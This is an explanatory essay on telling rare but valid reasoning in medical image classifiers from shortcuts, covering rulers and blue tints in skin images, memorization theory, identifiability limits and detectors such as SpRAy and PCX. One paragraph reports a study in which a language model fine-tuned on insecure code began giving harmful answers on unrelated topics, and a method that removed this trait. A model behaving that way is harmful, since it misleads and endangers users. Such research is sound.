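# Rare but valid model reasoning, and how domain experts tell it from shortcuts

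## What outlier, spurious and valid mean for a model's reasoning

Shortcut detection is the search for predictions that a trained machine-learning model bases on accidental patterns in its data rather than on what its developers meant it to learn. Much of the work concerns medical images, where a classifier can name the right disease for a reason unrelated to the patient's body. Many of the tools look for outliers, which are predictions or internal features that differ from the model's usual behaviour. But correct reasoning can also be unusual. Some signs of disease are rare, and a model that responds to one will look unusual on the few patients who have it.

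In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, on ISIC2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. They took the images of melanoma, a cancer of the pigment cells, and compared what the network had relied on for each image. One group of images stood clearly apart, and these had a ruler next to the lesion. The researchers also searched the network's internal features and found some that responded to rulers and others that responded to a "blueish tint". Someone then has to decide whether to correct the network so that it ignores the rulers and the tint.

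The ruler is clearly spurious because it isn't part of the lesion, but the blue tint is harder to classify. It may come from the equipment, since scanners differ slightly in colour, but dermatologists also look for blue. The clinical review *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* lists irregularly distributed blue-white structures among the frequent features of melanomas on the palms and soles that lack the typical patterns. Computer scientists have also built classifiers around the "blue-white veil", a hazy bluish area within a lesion, as in *Automatic Detection of Blue-White Veil and Related Structures in Dermoscopy Images* (2010). Pahde and colleagues list the tint among the artifacts and report no dermatologist's opinion on it. If the tint was veil, correcting the network would stop it from using a real sign of melanoma.

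### Strategies, concepts and relevance scores

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer contains many neurons, units that each produce a number (an activation) depending on the pattern in the previous layer's output. When people can name such a pattern, or feature, as "ruler" or "hair" for instance, it counts as a concept. A single neuron may represent a concept, but often several neurons represent the same one, or one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for concepts in directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of many neurons' activations. In both cases, a person names the feature by looking at the images that activate it most and describing what they have in common, so even a name like "blueish tint" is an interpretation.

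An activation shows that a pattern is present, but not that the prediction depended on it. A relevance score measures how much an input region or an internal feature contributed to one prediction. A common way to compute it is Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) compares to the laws of electrical circuits. The calculation starts from the network's output for one class, say melanoma, and distributes that amount backward layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed it, roughly in proportion to what each supplied, and the total stays the same. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 0.6 that got three quarters of its input from one neuron and one quarter from another would pass back 0.45 and 0.15. Because the calculation starts from one class, the scores apply to that class. Pahde and colleagues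 point out that a concept can therefore be an artifact for one diagnosis and a valid feature for another.

The relevance scores of all the features in a layer form a profile of how the network reached a particular prediction. The combination of features it relied on is its prediction strategy. The network can correctly label two melanoma images using different strategies, relying on the colours of the lesion in one and on a ruler in the other.

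Researchers judge whether a model's strategy is unusual by comparing it with the model's behaviour on a collection of samples called the reference set. An outlier strategy is one that lies far from those the model uses on most of that set. Detectors measure this as the distance between relevance profiles or similar summaries. The choice of reference set matters. Pahde and colleagues analysed one diagnosis at a time because, when all the classes are mixed together, the groups may only reproduce the diagnoses.

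Three more terms are easily confused: artifact, spurious correlation and shortcut. The ruler is an artifact, meaning something in the data that is not part of what the doctor is diagnosing. If rulers lie beside malignant lesions more often than beside benign ones because of how clinics took and collected the photographs, the dataset contains a spurious correlation. The model has a shortcut only if its melanoma score depends on the ruler, so a dataset may be full of spurious correlations that a given model never uses. Researchers also call shortcut use "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic until 1907, when observers found that he was reading his examiner's body language.

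### Rare or common, valid or spurious

A strategy can be rare or common, and separately it can be valid or spurious. Skin images supply an example for each combination.

| | Valid | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Asymmetry and three or more colours in a melanoma | Coloured patches stuck on the skin beside benign lesions |
| **Rare** | Bands of pigment along the skin ridges of a palm or sole | A ruler beside the lesion, in a group of melanoma images set apart from the rest |

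Outlier detection bears only on the difference between the rows. It gives no information about the columns.

The coloured patches show how common a spurious feature can be. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used 21,654 skin images, 19,372 of them benign, and found patches in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. A network trained without any correction learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was harmless. Relying on the patch would be ordinary behaviour on benign images like these. But band-aids can also belong in the bottom row. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) found the band-aid images of ISIC2019 in an isolated cluster.

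In the same work, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues found a shortcut by inspecting concepts one by one, but grouping the images by strategy produced no cluster for it. A model that estimates children's age from hand X-rays used the lead letter "L" that radiologists place on the plate to mark the side of the body. The dataset's makers had scaled all hands to a similar size, so the letter appeared larger beside younger children's hands and its size indicated their age.

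A model's typical strategy can be less valid than an outlier. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) examined how a classifier of everyday photographs predicted the class "carton". One typical strategy relied on a Chinese watermark, which is plainly a shortcut. In an outlier cluster, the cartons had cats inside, and the model used cat features to raise its confidence. It is at least debatable whether that is a shortcut, since cats often climb into boxes.

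The rare and valid cell needs the most care, because everything else depends on it. One example comes from acral melanoma, which grows on the palms, the soles and under the nails. Its best-known sign under the dermatoscope (a magnifier with its own light) is the parallel ridge pattern, in which the pigment follows the ridges of the skin markings. The review *Dermatoscopy of Neoplastic Skin Lesions* cites work by Lallas and colleagues that included 131 acral melanomas and put the pattern's specificity at 99%, meaning that only about one in a hundred of the comparison lesions showed it. Yet only 38% of the acral melanomas had it, and acral melanoma makes up less than 10% of melanomas in white patients. Multiplying these two figures suggests that fewer than 4 in 100 melanomas in a white population would show the pattern, though this is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different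 groups of people. A model that used the pattern would be relying on excellent evidence that is present in only a small share of its cases.

Whether the ridge pattern is rare depends on the reference set. About half of melanomas in Asian patients are acral, and Saida and colleagues found the pattern in 86.4% of the acral melanomas they studied in Japan. The same rough multiplication suggests that about 43 in 100 melanomas in Asian patients show it. A strategy that is an outlier in one hospital's archive could therefore be standard in another's, even though the sign means the same thing in both.

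A valid strategy can still give wrong answers. Canal-Garcia, Soria and colleagues (2023), in *Acral reed nevus with parallel ridge pattern*, describe a nine-year-old boy with a dark, slowly growing mark on a finger that showed the ridge pattern but was a benign mole. The review *A Narrative Review of the Evolution of Diagnostic Techniques and Treatment Strategies* also warns that some benign lesions have the pattern and advises doctors to weigh other clues. A strategy built on the sign would sometimes be wrong for a good reason, so a single error on a flagged image does not prove that the model used a shortcut.

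Pahde and colleagues (2025) write that outlier reasoning need not come from a spurious correlation and can be "(clinically) valid model behavior that is rarely used". Detecting shortcuts therefore often requires domain experts to inspect what the tool has flagged, ideally in a group that includes both clinicians and the model's developers. Adjudication is the experts' decision to label a flagged behaviour valid, a shortcut or undecided.

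Pahde and colleagues offer the statement as a caution and do not test it. They treat every outlier they show from their own models as an artifact, and they give no example of a rare strategy that an expert examined and judged valid. The ridge pattern shows that rare, reliable signs exist in medicine, but experiments would have to establish whether a network has learned such a sign and whether a detector would then flag it.

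### What "valid" can mean

Experts can only adjudicate if they agree on what they are deciding, and "spurious" is defined loosely in the research literature. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found only 12 that used a causal definition. The rest judged correlations by practical criteria. In 126 papers a good correlation was one that generalises to new data, in 104 one that is relevant to the task, in 80 one that does no harm, and in 53 one that a human would use. Many papers combined several of these criteria.

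For a medical model, three meanings of "valid" are worth keeping apart:

- The feature bears on the disease: it is part of the illness or a consequence of it in the body.
- The association holds in other hospitals, with other patients and equipment.
- The feature is proper to use for the decision at hand.

Likeness to human reasoning is deliberately left off the list. If only features that doctors already use could be valid, any unfamiliar sign would be spurious by definition, and there would be nothing left to inspect. Bell and Wang also note that developers often want systems that outperform people, which is hard to reconcile with requiring those systems to reason as people do.

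Sometimes all three meanings give the same answer. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues studied in 2018 with chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The model relied on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, and so did the share of patients with pneumonia. The token has nothing to do with a patient's lungs, the association would not hold at a new hospital, and no doctor would want a diagnosis based on it.

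Pacemakers are harder to classify. In CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, patients with an enlarged heart have a pacemaker more often than healthy patients do. Pahde and colleagues treat the pacemaker as an artifact, and it is not part of the enlargement. But people with heart disease receive pacemakers in every hospital, so the association may well hold elsewhere. Whether a model should use it depends on the task. It might do no harm in a rough count of heart patients in an archive, but a doctor looking for undiagnosed enlarged hearts gains little from a model that recognises people already under a cardiologist's care.

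A feature can also be informative and stable but still wrong to use. Bell and Wang give the example of a filter for abusive online comments. Minority groups are frequent targets of abuse, so a comment that mentions one is more likely to be abusive. But a filter that relies on such mentions will also remove innocent comments by and about those groups.

Saying that a correlation "holds in other hospitals" is incomplete without saying which hospitals. Bell and Wang observe that researchers seldom specify this, and that no correlation survives every conceivable change in the data. For example, the ridge pattern had a specificity of 99% in both Saida's and Lallas's studies, but the share of acral melanomas showing it was 86.4% in Saida's and 38% in Lallas's, with two other studies at 53% and 60.8%. A model that treated the pattern's presence as a sign of melanoma would therefore work well across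 hospitals, but one that also took its absence as reassurance would miss far more cancers in some places than in others.

Calling a feature "valid" is therefore too vague, because it can mean that the feature bears on the disease or that it is proper for the model to use it. Rieger and colleagues write that what counts as a right reason depends entirely on the practitioner deploying the model. That is about right for proper use, but it seems too strong for whether a feature bears on the disease, since pathology can settle much of that question.

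### Kinds of artifact

Some artifacts are easier for an expert to recognise than others. Pahde and colleagues first distinguish them by medical meaning. Some have none, such as a watermark that a scanning device stamps on the image. Others mean something to a doctor but have no causal effect on the outcome. Their example is the ink dermatologists use to mark the skin. The ink may record a dermatologist's suspicion that a lesion is malignant, so a network that responds to it could appear to detect malignancy while only repeating that suspicion.

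Artifacts also differ in how much of the image they affect. Band-aids and rulers are localised, so a heatmap, which colours each part of the image by its relevance score, can highlight them. A slight shift in colour or brightness from a different scanner affects every pixel, so an expert may see the heatmap highlight the lesion, as expected, even when the network is relying on the shift.

Artifacts can also overlap with valid evidence. A band-aid or a ruler may cover part of the lesion, so masking it out removes tissue needed for the diagnosis. The overlap can also occur inside the network, when one internal feature combines valid and spurious information. Pahde and colleagues mention colour patterns typical of certain lesions, which the network may represent together with natural variation in skin tone. An expert cannot correctly label such a feature as either valid or spurious, because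 it is partly both.

The blueish tint could belong to almost any of these kinds. A tint from the scanner should also appear on the healthy skin around the lesion, whereas a veil should stay within the lesion. *Learning to Detect Blue-white Structures in Dermoscopy Images with Weak Supervision* (2015) reports that a veil's colours fall in a restricted range, so researchers could measure whether the tint matches. They could also remove the blue to make a counterfactual image, an altered copy meant to change the model's prediction, and check whether the melanoma score drops. A drop would show that the network responds to blue, but not whether the blue came from disease or equipment, or whether the same neurons respond to both.

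## Why data alone cannot separate a rare valid feature from a shortcut

More photographs from the same clinics would not settle whether a blue tint comes from disease or from equipment, because the tint can accompany melanoma equally often in either case. They would only give a more precise estimate of that frequency. Theorists have studied several forms of this problem, mostly outside medicine, and their results hold only under assumptions that a medical dataset may not meet.

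### Why an accurate model has to fit rare cases

Developers could try to avoid the problem by training a model to ignore rare cases, so that any unusual strategy would be suspect. Feldman (2019) shows in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this would make the model less accurate. He treats each class of images as a mixture of subgroups, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. Many subgroups, called singletons, will then contribute exactly one image to the training set.

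Whether a singleton is worth learning depends on how common its subgroup is. If the subgroup makes up about 1 in n of all cases, the model will probably see it again, and Feldman calls it "atypical". If the subgroup is far rarer than that, the model may never see another example, and he calls it an "outlier". "Outlier" here refers to how rare a subgroup is, not how far a strategy is from the others. A learner can't tell from one image which kind of subgroup it came from, so it can only benefit from the atypical examples by learning the outliers too.

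Feldman's theorem puts a price on leaving singletons unlearned:

> expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons that the trained model mislabels

Both errors are rates on new cases, and "lowest achievable" means by any learning method given the same data. The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a subgroup that has turned up exactly once:

> τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

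Here α is a subgroup's frequency, and E averages over the frequencies a subgroup might have. The chance of seeing a subgroup exactly once in n images is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The formula averages the possible frequencies, weighting each by that chance. The full theorem adds similar terms for subgroups seen twice, three times and so on.

In one of Feldman's examples, half of all cases come from subgroups with frequency 1/n, and the other half from subgroups with frequency 1/n². With n = 1,000, that means 500 subgroups that each supply one case in a thousand and 500,000 that each supply one in a million. A training set of 1,000 images would contain roughly 684 singletons (images that are the only one from their subgroup), about 184 from the more common subgroups and 500 from the rarer ones. Only the 184, about 27% of the singletons, are worth learning, but a model that skipped all the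 singletons would give up on subgroups that make up about 18% of future cases. An algorithm that knew every subgroup's frequency could safely skip the rarest ones, as Feldman points out, but the training data do not contain those frequencies.

He also gives figures for a more natural long tail, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 images, about 17% of the images are singletons. A model that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum. The optimal error is about 15% when there are ten balanced classes.

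Feldman calls a label memorised if the model predicts it after training on that example but is unlikely to do so after training only on the rest of the data. Memorising can improve accuracy even when some labels are wrong. In an extension of the theorem, failing to fit a singleton adds less error the more doubtful its label is, but it still adds some as long as the observed label is the most likely one. The survey *SoK* (2023) concludes from this that, during training, mislabelled samples are statistically indistinguishable from useful samples of rare subgroups.

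The argument holds only if the rare labels are hard to infer from the rest of the data and learning one member of a subgroup helps with the others. Subgroups with frequencies near 1/n must also make up a substantial share of the cases, since Feldman proves that without them the loss in accuracy from not memorising becomes negligible. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) raises doubts about how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang later tested the theory by removing memorised examples from real training sets.

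The theorem means that we should expect a good model to treat some cases unusually, so when a detector flags a strategy, its rarity alone is not evidence of a fault. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular rare strategy is valid, because it concerns labels, not the features a model uses to reach them. For example, a network could fit the only image of some subgroup by responding to the ruler in it. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes a worse case, in which a model relies on a spurious feature for most examples and memorises the exceptions, so some of its unusual predictions would only compensate for a shortcut. Its training error is then close to zero, so training no longer pushes it to learn the proper feature.

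More data would help with singletons, because a second and third example show how common a subgroup is. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) argues that with more examples, a learner can average out their accidental details and memorise less. But more data of the same kind do not show where a feature came from.

### Two datasets with the same counts

In a hypothetical example, a collection has 1,000 images of skin lesions. Of these, 200 show malignant lesions and 20 show a small blue spot at the lesion's edge.

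| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue spot** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **No blue spot** | 182 | 798 | 980 |

This table could describe two different datasets. In the first, the spot is a rare sign that the tumour itself produces. In the second, it is a pen mark made by staff at one clinic, where other doctors send their most suspicious cases. In both, 90% of lesions with the spot are malignant, against about 19% of the rest. Learning the spot would help a network equally in either dataset, and its accuracy on held-out images from the same source would be the same. The spot could receive the same relevance scores, and an outlier detector would find the same 2% of images. With a thousand times as many photographs, the estimate of 90% would be very precise but still the same in both datasets.

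Ink and tumour often look different enough for a person to tell them apart at a glance, but that person is using knowledge about pens and skin that the table does not contain. With something like a faint tint, appearance may not be enough.

As with the blue tint, erasing the spot from the image file would show only that the network uses it. The intervention has to take place in the clinic, where staff could clean the skin and photograph the same 20 lesions again. Cleaning would remove a pen mark but not a sign of the tumour. Staff could also mark patients at random and check whether the marked lesions are malignant more often than the others.

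Data from a second clinic can also help tell a pen mark from a tumour sign, if the clinic's marking habits differ. Say this clinic also has 200 malignant lesions among 1,000. If the spot is a pen mark and staff mark 20 lesions for reasons unrelated to cancer, about 4 of the 20 will be malignant. If the spot is a tumour sign and the clinic uses no ink, about 18 of every 20 lesions with the spot should be malignant, as at the first clinic. But if the second clinic has copied the first clinic's marking habits, a pen mark will also give about 18 of 20, and the comparison won't separate the two explanations.

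The comparison should look at how often the spot occurs among malignant lesions and among benign lesions separately, because the percentage of spotted lesions that are malignant also depends on how common cancer is at each clinic. Suppose the second clinic screens healthy people and finds only 20 malignant lesions in 1,000. If the spot is a true sign that appears in 9% of malignant and 0.25% of benign lesions, as in the table, it would turn up in about 1.8 malignant and 2.5 benign lesions. The percentage of spotted lesions that are malignant would drop from 90% to about 42%, although the disease had not changed.

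Some formal definitions of "spurious" do not distinguish the two datasets. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, counts any attribute as spuriously correlated if its presence changes the probability of a label. The blue spot meets that definition even when it is a tumour sign. The method then tests which of these attributes the model relies on, but does not test whether it should. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) does distinguish the datasets. It defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the answer during training, beyond what the core feature provides, but adds none after deployment. Applying this definition requires deployment data, which developers don't have while training.

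The strength of a feature's association with the label does not show whether the feature is valid or a shortcut. *FiLoRA* (2026) compared how well core features alone and spurious features alone separated the labels in several datasets. The differences were small, and in some cases the spurious features did better.

### The impossibility result

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this point in *ZIN*. They assume that the data come from several environments, such as hospitals or time periods, and that nobody has recorded which case came from which. They treat an invariant feature as a direct cause of the label, so its relation to the label stays the same in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation can change. They show that an algorithm cannot, in general, find the invariant features from the pooled inputs and labels alone.

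Their counterexample has two yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label. Each column of the table shows how often a feature agrees with the label under two different accounts of how the data arose.

| | First feature, if it is the invariant one | Second feature, if the first is invariant | First feature, if the second is invariant | Second feature, if it is the invariant one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
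| **Environment 1** | 75% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| **Environment 2** | 75% | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| **Pooled** | 75% | 85% | 75% | 85% |

The bottom row is the same under both accounts, and so is every finer detail of the pooled data. Under either account, both features agree with the label in 63.75% of cases, only the first in 11.25%, only the second in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. Separating the data by environment shows which feature is stable, but an algorithm given only the pooled data cannot determine this.

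The theorem generalizes the example. For any pooled distribution with spurious features of this kind, Lin and colleagues construct another process that yields exactly the same distribution but in which at least one of those features counts as invariant. In the simplest case, the proof swaps the roles of the two features. The new process starts with the spurious feature, generates the label using its observed probabilities given that feature, and then generates the old invariant feature using its observed probabilities given both the label and the spurious feature. Multiplying these probabilities gives the original distribution.

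Lin and colleagues also tried this on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In one dataset the label followed the digit's shape, and in the other the colour. A method called EIIL, which infers the environments from a first model's behaviour, scored 67.2% on test data when shape was the right feature and 17.8% when colour was. It had a built-in bias towards shape that happened to suit the first dataset. A method given the true environments scored 66.4% on the first dataset and 84.7% on the second.

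Automatic methods can still be useful, but when one succeeds on pooled data, it does so partly because of an assumption about what spurious features look like. For example, users who treat every hit from an outlier detector as a shortcut assume that spurious strategies are rare and valid ones are common. The skin images contain exceptions to both assumptions, since the coloured patches are spurious but common and the ridge pattern is valid but rare.

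### Causal definitions leave a choice to people

Researchers who define spuriousness causally reach a similar limit. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses Z to denote something that ought not to affect a prediction. A model is counterfactually invariant to Z if changing Z, with everything else equal, would not change the model's output. For a skin classifier, Z might be whether the clinic marks its patients' skin.

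Nobody can observe the same photograph in both of those worlds, so Veitch and colleagues derive patterns that an invariant model must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. In their text examples, readers judge a review helpful because of what it says, so the text causes the label, whereas a reviewer's star rating causes the text. Skin images mostly resemble the second case, since disease changes how a lesion looks. The model's scores must then be unrelated to Z among cases with the same label, so malignant lesions with and without a pen mark should receive the same spread of scores. In one experiment on product reviews, training a model to show the wrong pattern made it more sensitive to the sentiment it was supposed to ignore.

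An analyst cannot use this kind of test to choose Z. A good model would fail it on the dataset where the blue spot is a tumour sign, because the model should give higher scores to melanomas that show the sign. Veitch and colleagues say that whether a dependence is spurious is "a problem-specific judgement" for each analyst. They also show that their patterns are necessary but not sufficient for invariance, and describe this gap as a fundamental restriction of observational data. Choosing the wrong Z also does harm, because an invariant model discards everything that Z influences, even information that would be useful in every setting.

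Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object to treating all suspicious features the same way. They use two quantities from causal theory:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label.

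A director's name in a film review is rarely necessary or sufficient for determining the correct label, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary for telling whether two sentences contradict each other, but it isn't sufficient, so a model that calls them contradictory whenever it sees "not" is making a mistake. Word overlap between two sentences is also necessary but insufficient. When Joshi and colleagues removed information about this overlap from a language model's internal representation, accuracy fell sharply. Removing information about a planted "!!" made little difference.

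Blue in a skin lesion may well be like "not", informative in combination with where the colour lies and how irregular it is. The definitions do not carry over to medicine unchanged, because editing a photograph does not change the biopsy result, whereas editing a sentence can change its correct label. The question for medicine is whether a lesion that truly lacked the blue would be as likely to be malignant, which is a question about pathology. Joshi and colleagues say that domain knowledge is often enough to judge which type a feature is, and that calculating the probabilities requires a person to go through altered examples.

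### What more sites, metadata and experts can add

The impossibility result applies only when the environments are unknown, and hospitals do record where images come from. Collecting data from more sites can therefore get around the result in principle, provided the sites differ in the right way. It can expose shortcuts such as the token on the chest X-rays, whose position differed between hospitals.

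Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much the behaviour of spurious features varies between environments. Without such variation, the stable features can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data. Less data is needed as the variation grows, and in one of their settings, halving the variation quadruples the required sample. A few very different sites can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. Ten clinics in one chain that follow the same marking protocol would be little more useful than one clinic.

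These results assume linear relations and bell-shaped distributions, so the exact rates should not be applied to an image network. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also finds, under stated conditions, that differences between environments can identify a stable feature that similar environments leave undetermined. Zhou and colleagues add that a stable feature may be identifiable but impractical to find. They construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find the feature from a moderate amount of data but, if their hardness assumption is true, no practical algorithm could. These problems are worst cases and may never arise in a clinic.

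Even a well-chosen new site may have too few examples of a rare feature to show whether the feature is valid or a shortcut. If a sign appears in one image in a thousand, a site with 2,000 images will supply about two examples.

Metadata such as the date, the scanner or the place can be used in place of known environments. Lin and colleagues give two conditions for this to work. The valid features must keep the same relation to the label in every grouping that the metadata could produce, and for each spurious feature at least one grouping must change its relation to the label. In their setting both conditions are necessary, and together with some technical assumptions they are sufficient. The first condition rules out metadata that are a direct cause or effect of the label. In a test on classifying land cover from satellite data, using location as the metadata gave 66.1% accuracy on a new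 continent, while using climate variables gave 62.5%. The researchers attributed the lower figure to climate itself containing information about land cover. Similarly, in medicine, grouping patients by a referral code that records a doctor's suspicion of cancer could make a valid sign look unstable. Someone choosing the metadata therefore already has to know roughly how they relate to the disease.

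Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) present an apparent counterexample in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They study language models that pick up an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrow dataset. One model learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers on unrelated topics. Their method identifies the trait from the change in the model's weights, without labels for it. It removed the harmful answers while keeping 98% of the performance on the coding task.

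The proof by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assumes that the trait appears in the same form in every training example, that the task is varied, and that the trait changes the weights much more strongly than the task does, which they summarise as "spurious means surprising". None of these assumptions fits a feature found in 2% of images, and a rare sign of disease could change the weights as much as a pen mark does. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold when the assumptions fail, and they advise users to inspect what the method finds and judge it using domain knowledge.

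Telling a rare valid feature from a shortcut therefore requires a claim about how the feature came to be in the image, such as "tumours produce this" or "clinic staff draw this". An expert can supply that claim from knowledge gained outside the dataset, such as from biopsies, other hospitals, anatomy or having watched how staff take the photographs. Similarly, in Feldman's setting, a dermatologist who recognises a lone image as acral melanoma knows something about how often such cases occur.

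The expert's advantage depends on that outside evidence. If nobody has studied a pattern, an experienced dermatologist looking at the same 20 images is in much the same position as the algorithm. The dermatologist should then answer "undecided" and ask for new photographs or photographs from a different clinic. An expert can also be confident but wrong about where a feature comes from, and any correction based on that judgement will repeat the mistake.

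### How many flags would be shortcuts

Even a very sensitive detector can produce mostly false alarms if rare valid strategies outnumber rare shortcuts. In another example with invented figures, 100 of 10,000 predictions use rare valid strategies, 50 use rare shortcuts and the other 9,850 are ordinary. The detector responds only to unusualness, so it flags the same share of both rare types, here 90%. The third column shows the results if it flags nothing else, and the fourth shows them if it also flags 1% of ordinary predictions.

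| | Predictions | Flags, no ordinary ones | Flags, with 1% of ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare shortcuts** | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| **Rare valid strategies** | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| **Ordinary predictions** | 9,850 | 0 | about 99 |
| **All** | 10,000 | 135 | about 234 |
| **Share of flags that are shortcuts** | | 33% | 19% |

In the better case, a developer who suppressed everything the detector flagged would remove 45 uses of a shortcut and 90 uses of valid evidence. If the detector also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary predictions, fewer than one flag in five is a shortcut, because ordinary predictions make up almost the whole collection.

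A more sensitive detector would not help. If it caught every rare strategy of both types, 50 of 150 flags would be shortcuts, still only a third. A stricter threshold might remove ordinary predictions from the list, but the valid strategies would remain as long as they are as unusual as the shortcuts. The share of shortcuts rises above a third only if the detector flags them at a higher rate than valid strategies. If it flagged 90% of the shortcuts but only 30% of the valid strategies, 45 of 75 flags would be shortcuts. To do that, it would need information related to validity, such as a list of known artifacts or scanner records.

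The result also depends heavily on the invented ratio of rare shortcuts to rare valid strategies. With 100 rare shortcuts and 50 rare valid strategies, two thirds of the flags would be shortcuts, and the same detector would look quite useful. If researchers tested it on data with planted shortcuts and no rare valid strategies, all 45 of its flags would be correct in the better case.

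## What outlier detectors find when shortcuts are planted

Researchers usually test shortcut detectors on known artifacts, either planted in the images or labelled earlier. This gives them a correct answer to check the detector against, which nobody has for the blueish tint.

Most of the detectors work from a table with one row for each image and one column for each neuron in a chosen layer. Each cell holds the neuron's relevance score for that image's prediction. Detectors can compare rows to find images the network handled unusually, or columns to find neurons that play an unusual part.

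### Comparing images

In its original form, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes a heatmap for every image of one class and measures how much each pair of heatmaps differs. Spectral clustering then links each heatmap to the ones most like it and divides the resulting network where the links are sparse. A person looks through the images in any group that is separate from the rest. Pahde and colleagues recount that SpRAy exposed a classifier that relied on photographers' watermarks to recognise horses.

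Two heatmaps match only if their highlighted areas are in roughly the same place. A watermark that always sits in one corner meets that condition, but a ruler can lie on any side of a lesion and at any angle. Anders and colleagues therefore applied SpRAy to relevance scores inside the network. A neuron that responds to rulers gets a high score wherever the ruler lies, especially if the analyst keeps only the neuron's highest score across the image.

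The usual measure of difference between two such profiles is cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For example, suppose three neurons respond to colour, asymmetry and rulers. An image with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 has a distance of zero from one with scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, because the proportions are the same. The first image has a distance of about 0.84 from one with scores of 0.1, 0 and 0.6.

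In the melanoma experiment by Pahde and colleagues, clustering heatmaps left the images with rulers scattered among the others, but clustering internal relevance scores put them in a group of their own. Both methods detected a black circle around the lesion, like those a microscope leaves, because it is always in the same place.

A large dataset can produce many clusters, so Anders and colleagues also ranked them by how cleanly a straight boundary separates each one from the others. The reviewer saves time by seeing the most distinct clusters first.

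### Scoring a single prediction

SpRAy sorts images that have already been collected. Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), the method introduced in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, can also score a new prediction. It treats each training image of a class as a point whose coordinates are its relevance scores, and describes these points as a few overlapping clouds. Each cloud is a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. Its centre is a prototype, meaning a typical prediction strategy for the class. Together the clouds form a Gaussian mixture:

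> p(ν) = λ₁ N(ν; μ₁, S₁) + λ₂ N(ν; μ₂, S₂) + …
>
> N(ν; μ, S) = (2π)^(−n/2) · det(S)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (ν − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (ν − μ))
>
> L(ν) = log p(ν)

ν is the list of n relevance scores for one image. Each cloud has a centre μ and a covariance matrix S, which gives how much each score varies and which scores vary together. The weight λ is the cloud's share of the class, and the weights add up to one. L is the log-likelihood, and a low value means the image's profile is far from every prototype, so the prediction is an outlier.

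As an example with invented numbers, suppose a layer has four neurons, which respond to colour, asymmetry, rulers and the parallel ridge pattern. The melanoma class has two prototypes. The first covers 60% of the images and has average scores of 0.7 for colour and 0.2 for asymmetry. The second covers the other 40% and averages 0.2 for colour and 0.7 for asymmetry. Both average zero for rulers and ridges. Every score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1.

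| | Colour | Asymmetry | Ruler | Ridge pattern | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary image** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| **Image with a ruler** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | −26.0 |
| **Image with the ridge pattern** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | −26.0 |

The ordinary image is close to the first prototype, and its squared differences from it add up to 0.02. Dividing that by twice the variance (2 × 0.1² = 0.02) and making it negative gives an exponent of −1. On the log scale, the constants in front of the exponential add 5.5 and the 60% weight subtracts 0.5, so the score is 4.0. The second prototype is too far away to change the result. The score can be above zero because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed one. For the ruler image, the squared differences add up to 0.62, so the exponent is −31 and the score is about −26.

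The ridge-pattern image gets the same score as the ruler image because the formula measures only how far a profile is from the prototypes, not what the neurons respond to. PCX can still show which concepts the network over- or underused, by subtracting the prototype from the image's profile. Here the difference is +0.6 for the ruler in one image and +0.6 for the ridge pattern in the other, which a dermatologist could act on. In one published example, the network relied more on water and less on red than usual to recognise a flamingo.

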